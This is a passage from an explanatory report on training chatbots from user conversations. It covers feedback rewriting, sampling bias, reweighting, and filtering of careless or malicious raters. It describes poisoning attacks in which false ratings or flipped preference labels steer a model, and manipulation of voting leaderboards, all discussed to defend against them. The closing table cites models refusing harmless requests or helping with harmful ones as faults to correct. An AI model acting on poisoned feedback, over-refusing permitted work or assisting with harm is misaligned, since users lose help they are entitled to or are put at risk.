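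UNO deals more directly with bad feedback. A model turns each user's comments into rules, such as "use a non-technical style", and rewrites the answer to follow them. It also predicts these rules from the request alone. If the predictions are close to the users' rules for a group of similar requests, the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers and checks that the training helped. Otherwise, the feedback may be useful new information or nonsense, and the model can't distinguish the two. In that case, UNO trains a separate critic that suggests revisions when similar requests arrive, which limits the damage from bad feedback.

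These precautions made a large difference. When Wang, Su and colleagues trained on the same rewritten answers with ordinary imitation or DPO, the model scored lower than before training in 10 of 16 comparisons. Their main results come from simulated users, but UNO also beat the other methods in a smaller test with 1,200 real WildChat conversations, scored by a reward model.

### Why the results differ

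The favourable studies contradict Liu and colleagues less than they first appear to. A model trained on criticized chats can improve for reasons other than the criticism. It may learn from a better model's answers, from its own best attempts, or from the format of a conversation. In studies that included a control with these other benefits but without the feedback, the control produced most or all of the gain.

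Simulated users also make the problem look easier than it is. Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. It met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones, or 96.7% and 54.0% after they adjusted for differences in the tasks. Real users change their minds, ask for two things at once and complain about answers that were correct.

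Results also depend on how chats are selected and how the model is trained on them. Kleine Buening and colleagues selected chats that contained user feedback. Training Qwen3-8B on these chats raised its AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points. Training it on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised the score by 1.4 points, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Choosing chats with complaints helped here because the method learns directly from the user's next message and gets little from a chat without feedback. But when the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers in the selected chats, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

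A developer can therefore get more from complaints by choosing which ones to act on. A program can count the words in the tenant's letter and search for the law, so the developer doesn't have to take the tenant's word for either fault. A complaint that code fails to run is just as easy to confirm. A program can't check a request for a warmer tone or a mention of a solicitor in the same way, so these are better kept in the chatbot's memory of that user.

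## Correcting for who talks most and who gives ratings

Even a developer who reads users' reactions correctly learns only what those particular users wanted. Four filters separate the public from the people in the training data: who uses the product, who talks to it most, who allows training and who gives ratings. Each filter lets some groups through more easily than others, which causes selection bias, and the effects multiply. The number of usable ratings from group g is roughly

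R_g = N_g · u_g · c_g · a_g · f_g

Here N_g is the number of people in group g, u_g the share who use the chatbot, c_g the number of chats per user, a_g the share of those chats that the developer may train on, and f_g the share of usable chats that receive a rating. Suppose two groups are equally large, but people in one are twice as likely to use the chatbot, chat twice as often, are 25% more likely to allow training and are twice as likely to rate. That group supplies ten ratings for every one from the other. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this imbalance, because the same differences affect the new chats.

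### Who uses the product

The most detailed figures on ChatGPT's users come from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product by July 2025. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and a fairly small share were about programming. Quartz reported that, among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages.

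Claude attracts different users than ChatGPT. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic classified about 37% of Claude conversations as computer and mathematical work. A model trained for one company's mix of requests would be poorly prepared for the other's. These figures also miss some of both companies' customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which updates the ChatGPT statistics, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

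Researchers outside the companies mostly work with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users are even more unusual. The figures below come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| English | 53% of turns | 78% of turns |
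| Next most common languages | Chinese, Russian | Portuguese, Russian, Chinese |
| Countries | United States 22%, Russia 16%, China 10% | Released records give no country |
| Topics of English conversations | Writing help and creative writing 62%, coding 7% | Mostly coding and software |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's safety filter | 6.1% | 3.1%, in a sample of 1,000 |

Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on a site popular with programmers and required no account, and people shared the link on Reddit. The researchers suspect that anonymity attracted users who wanted to discuss things they would avoid if they had to identify themselves. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that users had probably submitted with scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) reports that sessions in this collection,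 where people were mostly testing models, tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger version of WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to measure how much WildChat differs from an ordinary product. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. If a general assistant's users resembled Copilot's, a developer who trained it on WildChat as it stands would be using about six times as much creative writing as its own users ask for, and about a fifth as much travel.

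### Who talks most

A few heavy users can make a minority interest look common. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction in 573,453 English WildChat conversations. In a human-labeled sample, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction were fiction. Fiction, including stories and roleplay, made up 34% of all the conversations, but 2% of the users who asked for it accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user requested more than 30 versions of the same story. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%.

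These counts are approximate because WildChat has no accounts. Gupta and colleagues treated different internet addresses in the same state as one person if they sent similar prompts. Many people, such as a whole school, may also share one address. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks from their copy of WildChat. These were fewer than 0.2% of addresses but had produced about a fifth of the conversations.

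Suppose that five of a chatbot's 100 users have 200 chats each, and the other 95 have five each. The five heavy users supply 1,000 of the 1,475 chats, or 68%. If the developer keeps at most ten chats per user, the heavy users supply 50 of 525, or 9.5%.

The cap discards 950 chats, but those chats contained less information about users in general than their number suggests. One person's chats resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two chats from the same user on whatever the developer wants to measure, such as a liking for long answers, then n chats from that user are worth

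n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

chats from different people. With ρ = 0.2, 200 chats are worth 4.9 and ten chats are worth 3.6. The last 190 add very little, and no number of chats from one person can be worth more than five. This calculation applies to estimates of what people want. If a heavy user brings a hard new coding problem every day, each one may still teach the model something.

Heavy users' conversations are worth keeping for that reason. In a sample of about 12,000 Copilot users from 2024, Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active users wrote more complex messages and asked for more programming and professional writing, starting with their earliest conversations. Individual habits changed little over time. A developer therefore can't learn what occasional users want from heavy users' early conversations, and has to sample occasional users directly.

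A cap works best if the developer picks each person's chats at random from the whole period. Keeping each person's first ten chats would over-represent early experimenting, since Copilot users tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task later on than at the start. The developer also has to count chats per account before removing account IDs to protect privacy, because afterwards it can't distinguish one person with 200 chats from 200 people with one each.

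### Who allows training

There seems to be no public data on how many users of the major chatbots opt out of training, or on how they differ from other users. OpenAI's published statistics can't provide either because, according to OpenAI, their sample excludes users who opted out, as well as those who give an age under 18. The same people are missing from the training data and from the figures an outsider might use to correct it.

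Users who opt out probably differ from those who don't. A lawyer with confidential papers has more reason to opt out than someone who wants a recipe, and people who read settings pages probably know more about software than people who don't. Business accounts are usually excluded by default, so a developer may see a lot of homework and very few contracts. We can't tell from this how large the bias is, or even its direction for a particular preference.

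Companies could publish opt-out rates by country, language and type of plan without disclosing any conversation. A developer could compare its own rates with its training set to see which groups are most underrepresented, then look for volunteers or paid participants from those groups. It would still have to assume, for example, that lawyers who agree to take part ask for the same things as lawyers who refused.

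### Who gives ratings

Ratings come from an even smaller group of users, and heart reactions on Meta's chatbots are also rare. Whether users rate a response also depends on what they are using the chatbot for and where they are in the conversation. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's AI characters often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation.

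Suppose that companionship chats are 10% of traffic but receive 40% of the ratings, because people who talk to a chatbot as a friend press the buttons more. Of the people who rate companionship chats, 80% prefer a warmer style. Among raters of other chats, 40% do. The raw result is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

so a majority appears to want more warmth. The standard correction gives each rating from group g the weight

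w_g = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the data)

If the target is present traffic, a companionship rating gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and any other rating gets 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The corrected result is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

and the majority has changed sides. To use these weights in training, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight, or draws examples with probabilities in proportion to their weights.

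Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since some ratings now count for much more than others. Statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For 100 ratings, the weights add up to 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 1.5 = 100, and their squares add up to 40 × 0.0625 + 60 × 2.25 = 137.5. The effective sample size is 10,000 / 137.5, or about 73. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so 100 ratings are too few to be sure that most people don't want warmth. With 10,000 ratings, the margin would shrink to about one point. The uncorrected figure would become just as precise, but it would converge on 56%.

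Extreme weights are riskier. Suppose speakers of one language produce 10% of traffic but only one of the 100 ratings collected. That rating gets a weight of 10, so one person's taste decides a tenth of the result. Large weights also give more influence to anyone who pretends to belong to an underrepresented group. Developers can cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but brings back a little bias.

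Correcting for many characteristics at once can leave too few ratings for each combination. Twenty languages, ten purposes and three types of plan make 600 combinations, so 5,000 ratings would average about eight each. Raking, an old method from opinion polling, adjusts the weights to match the totals for language, then for purpose, then for plan, and repeats this until all three match. It needs only those totals, but it can miss a pattern found in just one combination, such as Portuguese speakers who want an unusual tone only in business letters.

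All these methods assume that within each group, people who rate have the same preferences as people who don't. Suppose 2% of users rate their ordinary chats, and 40% of them prefer warmth, compared with 55% of the 98% who don't rate. If the figures for companionship users are the same as before, the true figure for all traffic is 57%. The raw estimate of 56% would then be almost right by luck, and correcting it to 44% would introduce a large error that couldn't be detected from the ratings.

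Weighting also can't correct for a group that never appears in the data, because the formula would divide by that group's share, which is zero. A developer can learn more by asking a small random sample of users for a rating, including people who have never given one, and offering something in return. Some will still ignore the request, but if half answer, the developer hears from far more of the users who don't usually give ratings than if it waits for 2% to volunteer.

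### How Meta balances its sample

Nie and colleagues describe how Meta's CharacterFlywheel applies such corrections in three phases to a flow of chats too large to use in full. The team first filters the chats for privacy and safety. It then uses a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. An algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters and removes prompts that are too close to each other, keeping a set proportion of the total.

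Removing near-duplicates works well when one user sends the same story request 30 times. But it also reduces the share of requests for things that thousands of different people need, such as a birthday message. In the last phase, the team therefore draws a fixed quota from each category so that the sample matches either the original traffic or targets the team has chosen.

At least 10% of the sample must be first turns, meaning users' opening messages. These could otherwise become very rare, because a chat with 50 exchanges has only one opening. The team wants good first replies because they form a user's first impression. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, because the model might otherwise learn to make every character talk like the most popular ones. The team also balances the sample by region, language, conversation length and what the user was trying to do, and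 it monitors how clear and how difficult the prompts are.

The published rules set no limit per user. A person who talks all day to an obscure character could supply most of that character's conversations without breaking the 3% limit. Meta may have an unpublished per-user limit, but a developer who copies the published rules should add one.

Difficulty was the hardest quality to balance. It makes sense to train on prompts that the current model handles badly, and a common way to find them is to have the model answer each prompt several times and choose the prompts with the lowest average reward. When Nie and colleagues tried this, romantic and other roleplay prompts appeared in the sample at four times their proper rate.

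The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't force scores for different prompts onto a common scale. Meta's reward model happened to give lower scores in longer conversations, and roleplay chats tend to be long, so their low average scores reflected their length more than failures by the model.

The team switched to the variance of the scores, which measures how widely the scores for one prompt's answers differ. Suppose four replies in a long roleplay score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, while four letters to a landlord score 2.0, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.0. The roleplay has the lower average, −2.0 against 0.5, so the old rule would select it. Its variance is 0.005, compared with 1.6 for the letters. If the reward model gives every reply in a long chat the same penalty, the average falls but the variance doesn't change.

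Prompts whose answers vary in score also suit reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score. The letters show that the model can write a good one but often doesn't, and reinforcement learning can correct this kind of fault.

A prompt on which every answer fails in the same way also has low variance, so the new rule would miss some of the model's worst weaknesses. A reward model that scores at random would also produce high variance. Nie and colleagues still mention low scores alongside high variance when they describe how they choose prompts for reinforcement learning. A developer could use both measures and set a quota for each, so that a fault in one can't fill the sample with one kind of chat.

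### Whose preferences should count

Every weight depends on the choice of a target population, and that choice is not a statistical one. The warmth example used current traffic as its target. That treats each chat as one occasion for the model to help or fail, and gives more influence to people who depend on the product more. It also gives fiction a third of the weight in WildChat's English conversations.

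If every person counts equally, fiction's share is nearer 7%. A tenant who writes one important letter a year then has as much influence as someone who chats all day. But someone who typed "Hi" once and left also has as much influence as a nurse who uses the chatbot on every shift. A compromise is to weight each user by the square root of their number of chats. In the example of 100 users, the five heaviest would then have 25% of the influence, compared with 68% if every chat counts equally and 5% if every person does.

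"Present traffic" can mean either conversations or messages. For its 2025 study, OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly and picked a random message from each. For its later statistics, it sampled messages directly, so a conversation with 100 messages counts 50 times as much as one with two. OpenAI notes that this change altered some of the reported shares.

Both targets leave out people who don't use the product, including those who quit because it served them badly. Training only for those who stayed may make the product even less attractive to those who left, and the developer will then get even less data from them. Current users can also be a poor guide to next year's. At ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of users had typically masculine first names, Quartz reported, but by June 2025 more than half of weekly users had typically feminine ones, so weights based on the first users would have favored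 a group that later became the minority. OpenAI (2026) found that typically feminine names were still in the majority in early 2026 among users whose gender it could infer.

The way people use Copilot also changed quickly. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% in six months of 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such changes mainly to new users with different habits, since existing users changed their habits much less. A developer should therefore recalculate its weights for every training run.

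Representing all potential users is the fairest choice for a product that hopes to serve everyone, but the hardest to carry out. A developer can learn from a census how many people speak Bengali, but to learn what they would ask a chatbot they have never used, it has to recruit some of them and watch what they do. For a general assistant, it is sensible to start from present traffic, cap the number of conversations taken from heavy users, and reserve minimum shares for languages and purposes the developer wants to serve better. Test conversations, however, should keep the proportions of real traffic, including the full share from heavy users.

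### When groups want different things

These choices matter because people like different answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the best evidence of this. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. The ranking of the models depended on whose scores the researchers counted. Part of the difference may come from topics, since the participants chose what to talk about, and paid online volunteers are an unusual group. But a developer who took its ratings from one country could still have picked a different model as the best.

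Averaging turns such differences into a single score, and training then exaggerates the result. Suppose the corrected figure is right and 56% of people prefer a plainer style to a warmer one. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the plain style a lead of log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal solution is

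π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

where π_ref is the starting model and r is the reward. If the starting model used both styles equally and β is 0.1, the odds of a plain answer become (0.56 / 0.44)^10, or about 11 to 1. The trained model is plain 92% of the time, though 44% of people wanted warmth. If 80% had preferred the plain style, the odds would be about a million to one. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but it pushes in this direction, and correct weights don't prevent it.

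The developer can satisfy more users by letting the style depend on the conversation. In this example, a model that is always plain satisfies 56% of users, while one that is warm in companionship chats and plain elsewhere satisfies 62% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6). Remembering what each person has asked for could satisfy most of the rest, without the developer having to choose between their preferences when training the shared model.

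Serving some minorities of users better requires changing the shared model itself. Meta's characters often answered Hindi messages in English or added unrequested English translations. Nie and colleagues found that the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. Giving Hindi chats more weight would not have fixed this, because the same reward model would still have scored the replies. The team built training examples from the failures and collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model. The rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and on a deliberately hard test the rate of unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

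## Removing users who mislead the model on purpose

Weights and quotas correct for who gives ratings, but not for users who give false ratings on purpose, and a few such users can be enough to do harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user with no special access could, by rating responses, lastingly change how a model answers everyone. A developer who trains on ratings therefore has to look for false ones without discarding the honest ratings that resemble them.

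### Careless users, limit-testers and trolls

Careless users rate answers without reading them. They mean no harm, but their random ratings can still distort results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that when 10% of the votes in Chatbot Arena were careless, two of the three models it examined moved five places in the public rankings.

Users who test the model's limits want to find out what they can make it do. Training on their praise can teach the model the wrong behavior even when the praise is sincere, as with the praise for unsafe answers that Liu and colleagues found.

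Trolls deliberately give harmful input, as Tay's attackers did, or false feedback. Some otherwise honest users also exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters may misreport their opinions to pull a model towards their own views. Someone who slightly prefers short letters might give every long one a thumbs-down, even those they found useful.

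Rudeness is a poor way to identify trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages in a BlenderBot 3 sample to be poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. The other poor messages were off topic, made no sense or had some other fault.

People who write hostile messages often rate honestly. Xu and colleagues paid workers to judge replies from the same chatbot. In hostile conversations, the workers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A hostile user's thumbs-up was still evidence of a good reply, though weaker than an ordinary user's.

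### The SafetyMix experiment

Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to measure how well software can separate trolls from "helpers", their name for users who label messages honestly. They started with 30,000 messages written by crowdworkers, about 10% of them unsafe. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without swear words. The researchers gave each simulated user about ten messages and falsified some of the labels to imitate different kinds of troll.

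Each training set had 200 messages from about 20 users, half of whom were trolls. The researchers kept the sets small because larger ones would have made the task too easy. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were false. After training, the classifier labeled 1,000 new messages. The error rate gives equal weight to mistakes on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

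### Checking a message and then its author

A developer who doesn't know which labels are false can use one part of the data to check another:

1. Divide the messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the rest, and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat this for every part.
3. Remove each message whose label differs from the prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on the messages that remain.

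If most labels are honest, the classifiers learn to predict honest labels, and many false labels differ from their predictions. But this method doesn't use the fact that trolls tend to lie repeatedly. A second method counts how many of each user's labels differ from the predictions and removes everything from users who exceed a threshold. This also discards the true labels of a troll who lies only some of the time. Ju and colleagues therefore tried a combined filter, which removes the worst users entirely and then removes suspicious messages from everyone else.

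They also tried a softer method that scores each message partly on its author's record:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(x)

f(x) = y · p + (1 − y) · (1 − p)

Here y is the user's label for message x (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. The trust score f(x) is therefore the probability the classifier gives to the user's label. The term g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. The method removes messages that score below a threshold.

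Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, each submit the insult "People like you shouldn't have children." It has no swear words, so the classifier gives it only a 0.4 chance of being unsafe. Anna correctly marks it unsafe, and Ben falsely marks it safe.

| | Trust in this label, f | Trust in three other labels | Their average, g | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
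| Ben | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that looked only at this message would remove Anna's true label and keep Ben's false one. If the filter also used their records, it would reverse both decisions.

### How well the filters worked

The table gives the final classifier's error rate with each method. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the developer could remove every troll message and no others.

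| Simulated trolls | No filter | By message | By user | By user and message | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary: usually give the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| "Master": the same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| "Lazy": often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
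| "Safe": mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| "Unsafe": mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| "Gaslight": submit only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the avoidable error when the trolls were ordinary ones. It found 83% of the troll messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were troll messages. Discarding that much honest data was worthwhile when half the users were trolls, but the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when there were none. A large chatbot is likely to be much closer to having no trolls than to having half.

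Reversing suspicious labels instead of deleting the messages gave an error rate of 23% against ordinary trolls, compared with 19% for deletion.

### Unsafe messages marked safe

Every filter in the table made things worse against the "gaslight" trolls. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the original collection, a training set would have about ten unsafe messages with the right label and 100 with the wrong one. A classifier trained on part of this data would learn that hostile text is usually safe. Its predictions would then match many of the trolls' labels and contradict some of the helpers' correct "unsafe" labels.

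The results for filtering by message fit this explanation. The filter found only 12% of the troll messages, and 71% of what it removed came from helpers. Losing even a few true warnings would hurt the classifier, because Ju and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of messages marked safe and unsafe, so the few warnings made up half the examples. They also point out that the data had no correctly labeled difficult unsafe messages from which the classifier could have learned to recognize the others.

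This can't be the whole explanation, because filtering by user had the highest error rate even though it removed 63% of the troll messages and no other messages.

The problem applies to real logs because few users report their own abusive messages. If a developer treats every unreported message as acceptable, trolls' messages enter the data with a false "safe" label. The developer can partly avoid this by checking messages with a classifier trained only on labels from trusted people.

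### Tests on real users

In a test on real conversations, Ju and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. An existing safety classifier, trained on other data, supplied the trust scores. Scoring each message together with its author's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than scoring it alone, at various values of α. Shuster and colleagues planned to filter BlenderBot 3's data by user partly because of this result. But the test didn't include false ratings or show whether a chatbot trained on the filtered data would be better.

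Xu and colleagues later applied a user filter to BlenderBot 3's actual ratings. They removed users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed too often from a model's predictions, then trained a reward model on the remaining users' ratings.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings (94,428 collected) | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings after filtering by user | 82.0% |
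| Paid workers' labels (22,928 collected) | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' labels and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

The filter eliminated about one error in 15. Replacing the ratings with a quarter as many labels from paid workers eliminated about two errors in five. Paid workers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which favors their labels. Even so, a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from buying some trusted labels than from perfecting a filter.

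### Estimating how far to trust each rater

A filter has to keep or remove a rating, but a statistical model can give each rater a degree of trust. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability β to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that rater s prefers answer w to answer l is

σ( β_s · (r_w − r_l) )

where r is an answer's score and β_s lies between −1 and 1. If answer w scores two points higher, an ideal rater with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time. A random rater with β = 0 chooses it 50% of the time, and a troll with β = −1 only 12%. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together, and it outperformed several alternatives in experiments with many random and hostile raters.

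A rater who is reliably wrong provides useful information, because the developer can reverse their choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses a similar signed trust score to do this. Reversal is risky because, if the score is wrong, an honest minority's choices can be counted as the opposite of what they prefer.

The formula also gives the same probabilities if every score and every reliability changes sign, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which of two opposing camps is honest. The developer has to assume that most raters are honest, or include some raters it already trusts.

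These methods work best when many people judge the same answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, gives more weight to labels with a strong consensus. Chatbot users mostly rate answers that nobody else has seen, so there is usually no consensus to measure.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way around this. When a chatbot asks a user to choose between two answers, one can come from a stronger model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

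1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. Telling them apart takes many comparisons. After ten, a random clicker has a 17% chance of choosing the stronger model at least seven times, and an attentive user has a 15% chance of choosing it five times or fewer. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will also look inattentive. The scale stops at zero, so it doesn't distinguish a troll from a random clicker, but this doesn't matter to a developer who wants to exclude both.

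Deliberate lies are harder to handle than random mistakes because a troll can concentrate them on one subject. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that existing defences for training on stored preference data mainly address random errors and changes in the data. It proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberately reversed labels, but the developer has to guess how many to allow for.

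### Making false ratings expensive

Developers can also make it harder to submit false ratings in the first place. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied defences for Chatbot Arena with the site's developers. Leaving aside an attacker's preparation, the cost of submitting N false votes is

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ · (cost per account) + N · (cost per action)

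where m is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Requiring a login raises the cost per account, especially if each account needs a phone number. A limit on actions increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 20, for example, 1,000 false votes require 50 accounts.

The researchers suggest basing the limit on normal use, perhaps setting it at the median. That would restrict almost half of honest users, so a higher limit seems better for ordinary ratings. A developer can also let people rate as often as they like and cap how many of each person's ratings enter training. Requiring logins may also make people behave differently or stay away, because they are no longer anonymous.

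Account age is another clue that is easy to check. An attacker who needs 50 accounts will often create them all at once, so ratings from very new accounts could count for less until the accounts have some history. Patient attackers can get around this by waiting. Honest newcomers may also want different things from established users, so it makes more sense to delay using new accounts' ratings than to discard them.

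The same researchers tested whether a user's votes matched the pattern expected from honest voters. This caught attackers who promoted one model and otherwise voted at random, but not those who used the public rankings to imitate normal votes. Adding noise to the published rankings made imitators easier to catch but made the rankings less accurate. A chatbot developer has an advantage because it doesn't need to publish what normal ratings look like. The researchers concluded that none of this would stop an attacker with enough money to hire many people who vote normally most of the time.

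The test wrongly flags about 1% of honest users, so when trolls are rare, most of the users it flags may be honest. Suppose a service has a million raters, including 1,000 trolls, and the test catches 90% of the trolls. It would flag 900 trolls and 9,990 honest people, so only about one in 12 flagged users would be a troll. It is therefore better to examine flagged accounts more closely than to delete their ratings automatically.

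Comparing a flagged user's ratings with those of trusted reviewers can help with that closer examination. Companies that pay annotators often give them test questions with known answers. Cai and Li point out that this doesn't suit live users, because the developer can't control what they ask or require them to judge an answer twice. Instead, paid reviewers could judge some of the answers the user has already rated, if the developer has permission to show them the chats. The comparison is most useful when the answers can be checked against clear facts. For example, repeated thumbs-ups for letters that cite imaginary laws are better evidence of a problem than a preference for an unusual tone.

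### Honest users whom the filters remove

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a warning sign, so they can filter out honest users who hold a minority view. Suppose 10% of users consider a joke about their religion unsafe and the other 90% consider it safe. A classifier trained on all their labels will estimate about a 10% chance that the joke is unsafe. The minority's labels then get a trust score of 0.1, and a filter that checks each message alone removes them. The next classifier is trained only on labels from people who think the joke is safe.

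Including each user's record protects people who disagree on just one subject. If a user's other labels average 0.9, their label on the joke scores 0.5 instead of 0.1. Including the record doesn't protect people whose judgments differ from the majority's on many subjects, perhaps because they come from a different culture.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters that rank annotators by their answers. They used two sets of paid annotators that included known spammers, 15% of one set and 19% of the other. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. Beyond that, they removed many honest people who disagreed with the others, and the average answer moved away from the honest annotators' average. On one set, no filter classified annotators more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

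The filters failed partly because they looked for the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers resembled those of honest annotators, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, while honest annotators varied more. These spammers were trying to earn money quickly, so trolls with a political or commercial aim may behave differently.

Filtering out inconsistent people can also change what a model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express a real preference, so some of these changes may be improvements. But a developer who applies such a filter is also deciding what counts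 as harmful, and should examine the verdicts that change.

It is safer to remove users for behavior that no sincere opinion would explain, such as rating hundreds of long answers within a second of seeing them or running many accounts that submit identical ratings. For users who merely disagree with the majority, a developer can limit each person's influence and ask reviewers to check a sample. The developer should also compare removal rates across languages and countries before training. If the filter removes 2% of English speakers and 12% of Hindi speakers, the most likely explanation is a fault in the filter.

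## Deciding what to do with flagged chats

Safety systems also flag individual conversations. The tenant who wrote "If the money doesn't come, I know where he parks his car" was an honest user with an ordinary dispute, but a classifier flagged the chat as a possible threat. The simplest policy would be to drop every flagged chat from the training data. That would remove some bad examples, but also many of the conversations in which a model has to judge whether and how to help.

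Flags come from classifiers, user reports, and reviewers who read a sample of chats. Nie and colleagues at Meta used all three for the company's AI characters. They ran safety classifiers during chats and again on the traffic they sampled for training. Human reviewers examined characters that users had reported or whose automatic checks were inconclusive.

A flag doesn't show whether the user or the model did something wrong, or whether anyone did. A developer needs to separate at least four cases before deciding how to use the chat.

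| Case | Example | Fault in the answer | Main use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | The tenant asks how to damage the landlord's car, and the model declines | Perhaps none, or a lecturing tone | A good refusal to imitate |
| Harmful request, answered | The model explains how to do it | The model helped | The request with a new answer, and the old answer as a negative example |
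| Harmless request, refused | The tenant asks how to kill mould, and the model declines | The model was too cautious | The request with a helpful answer, and the refusal as a negative example |
| User in distress | The tenant writes that life is not worth living without a home | Depends on the response | An answer that clinicians have written or checked |

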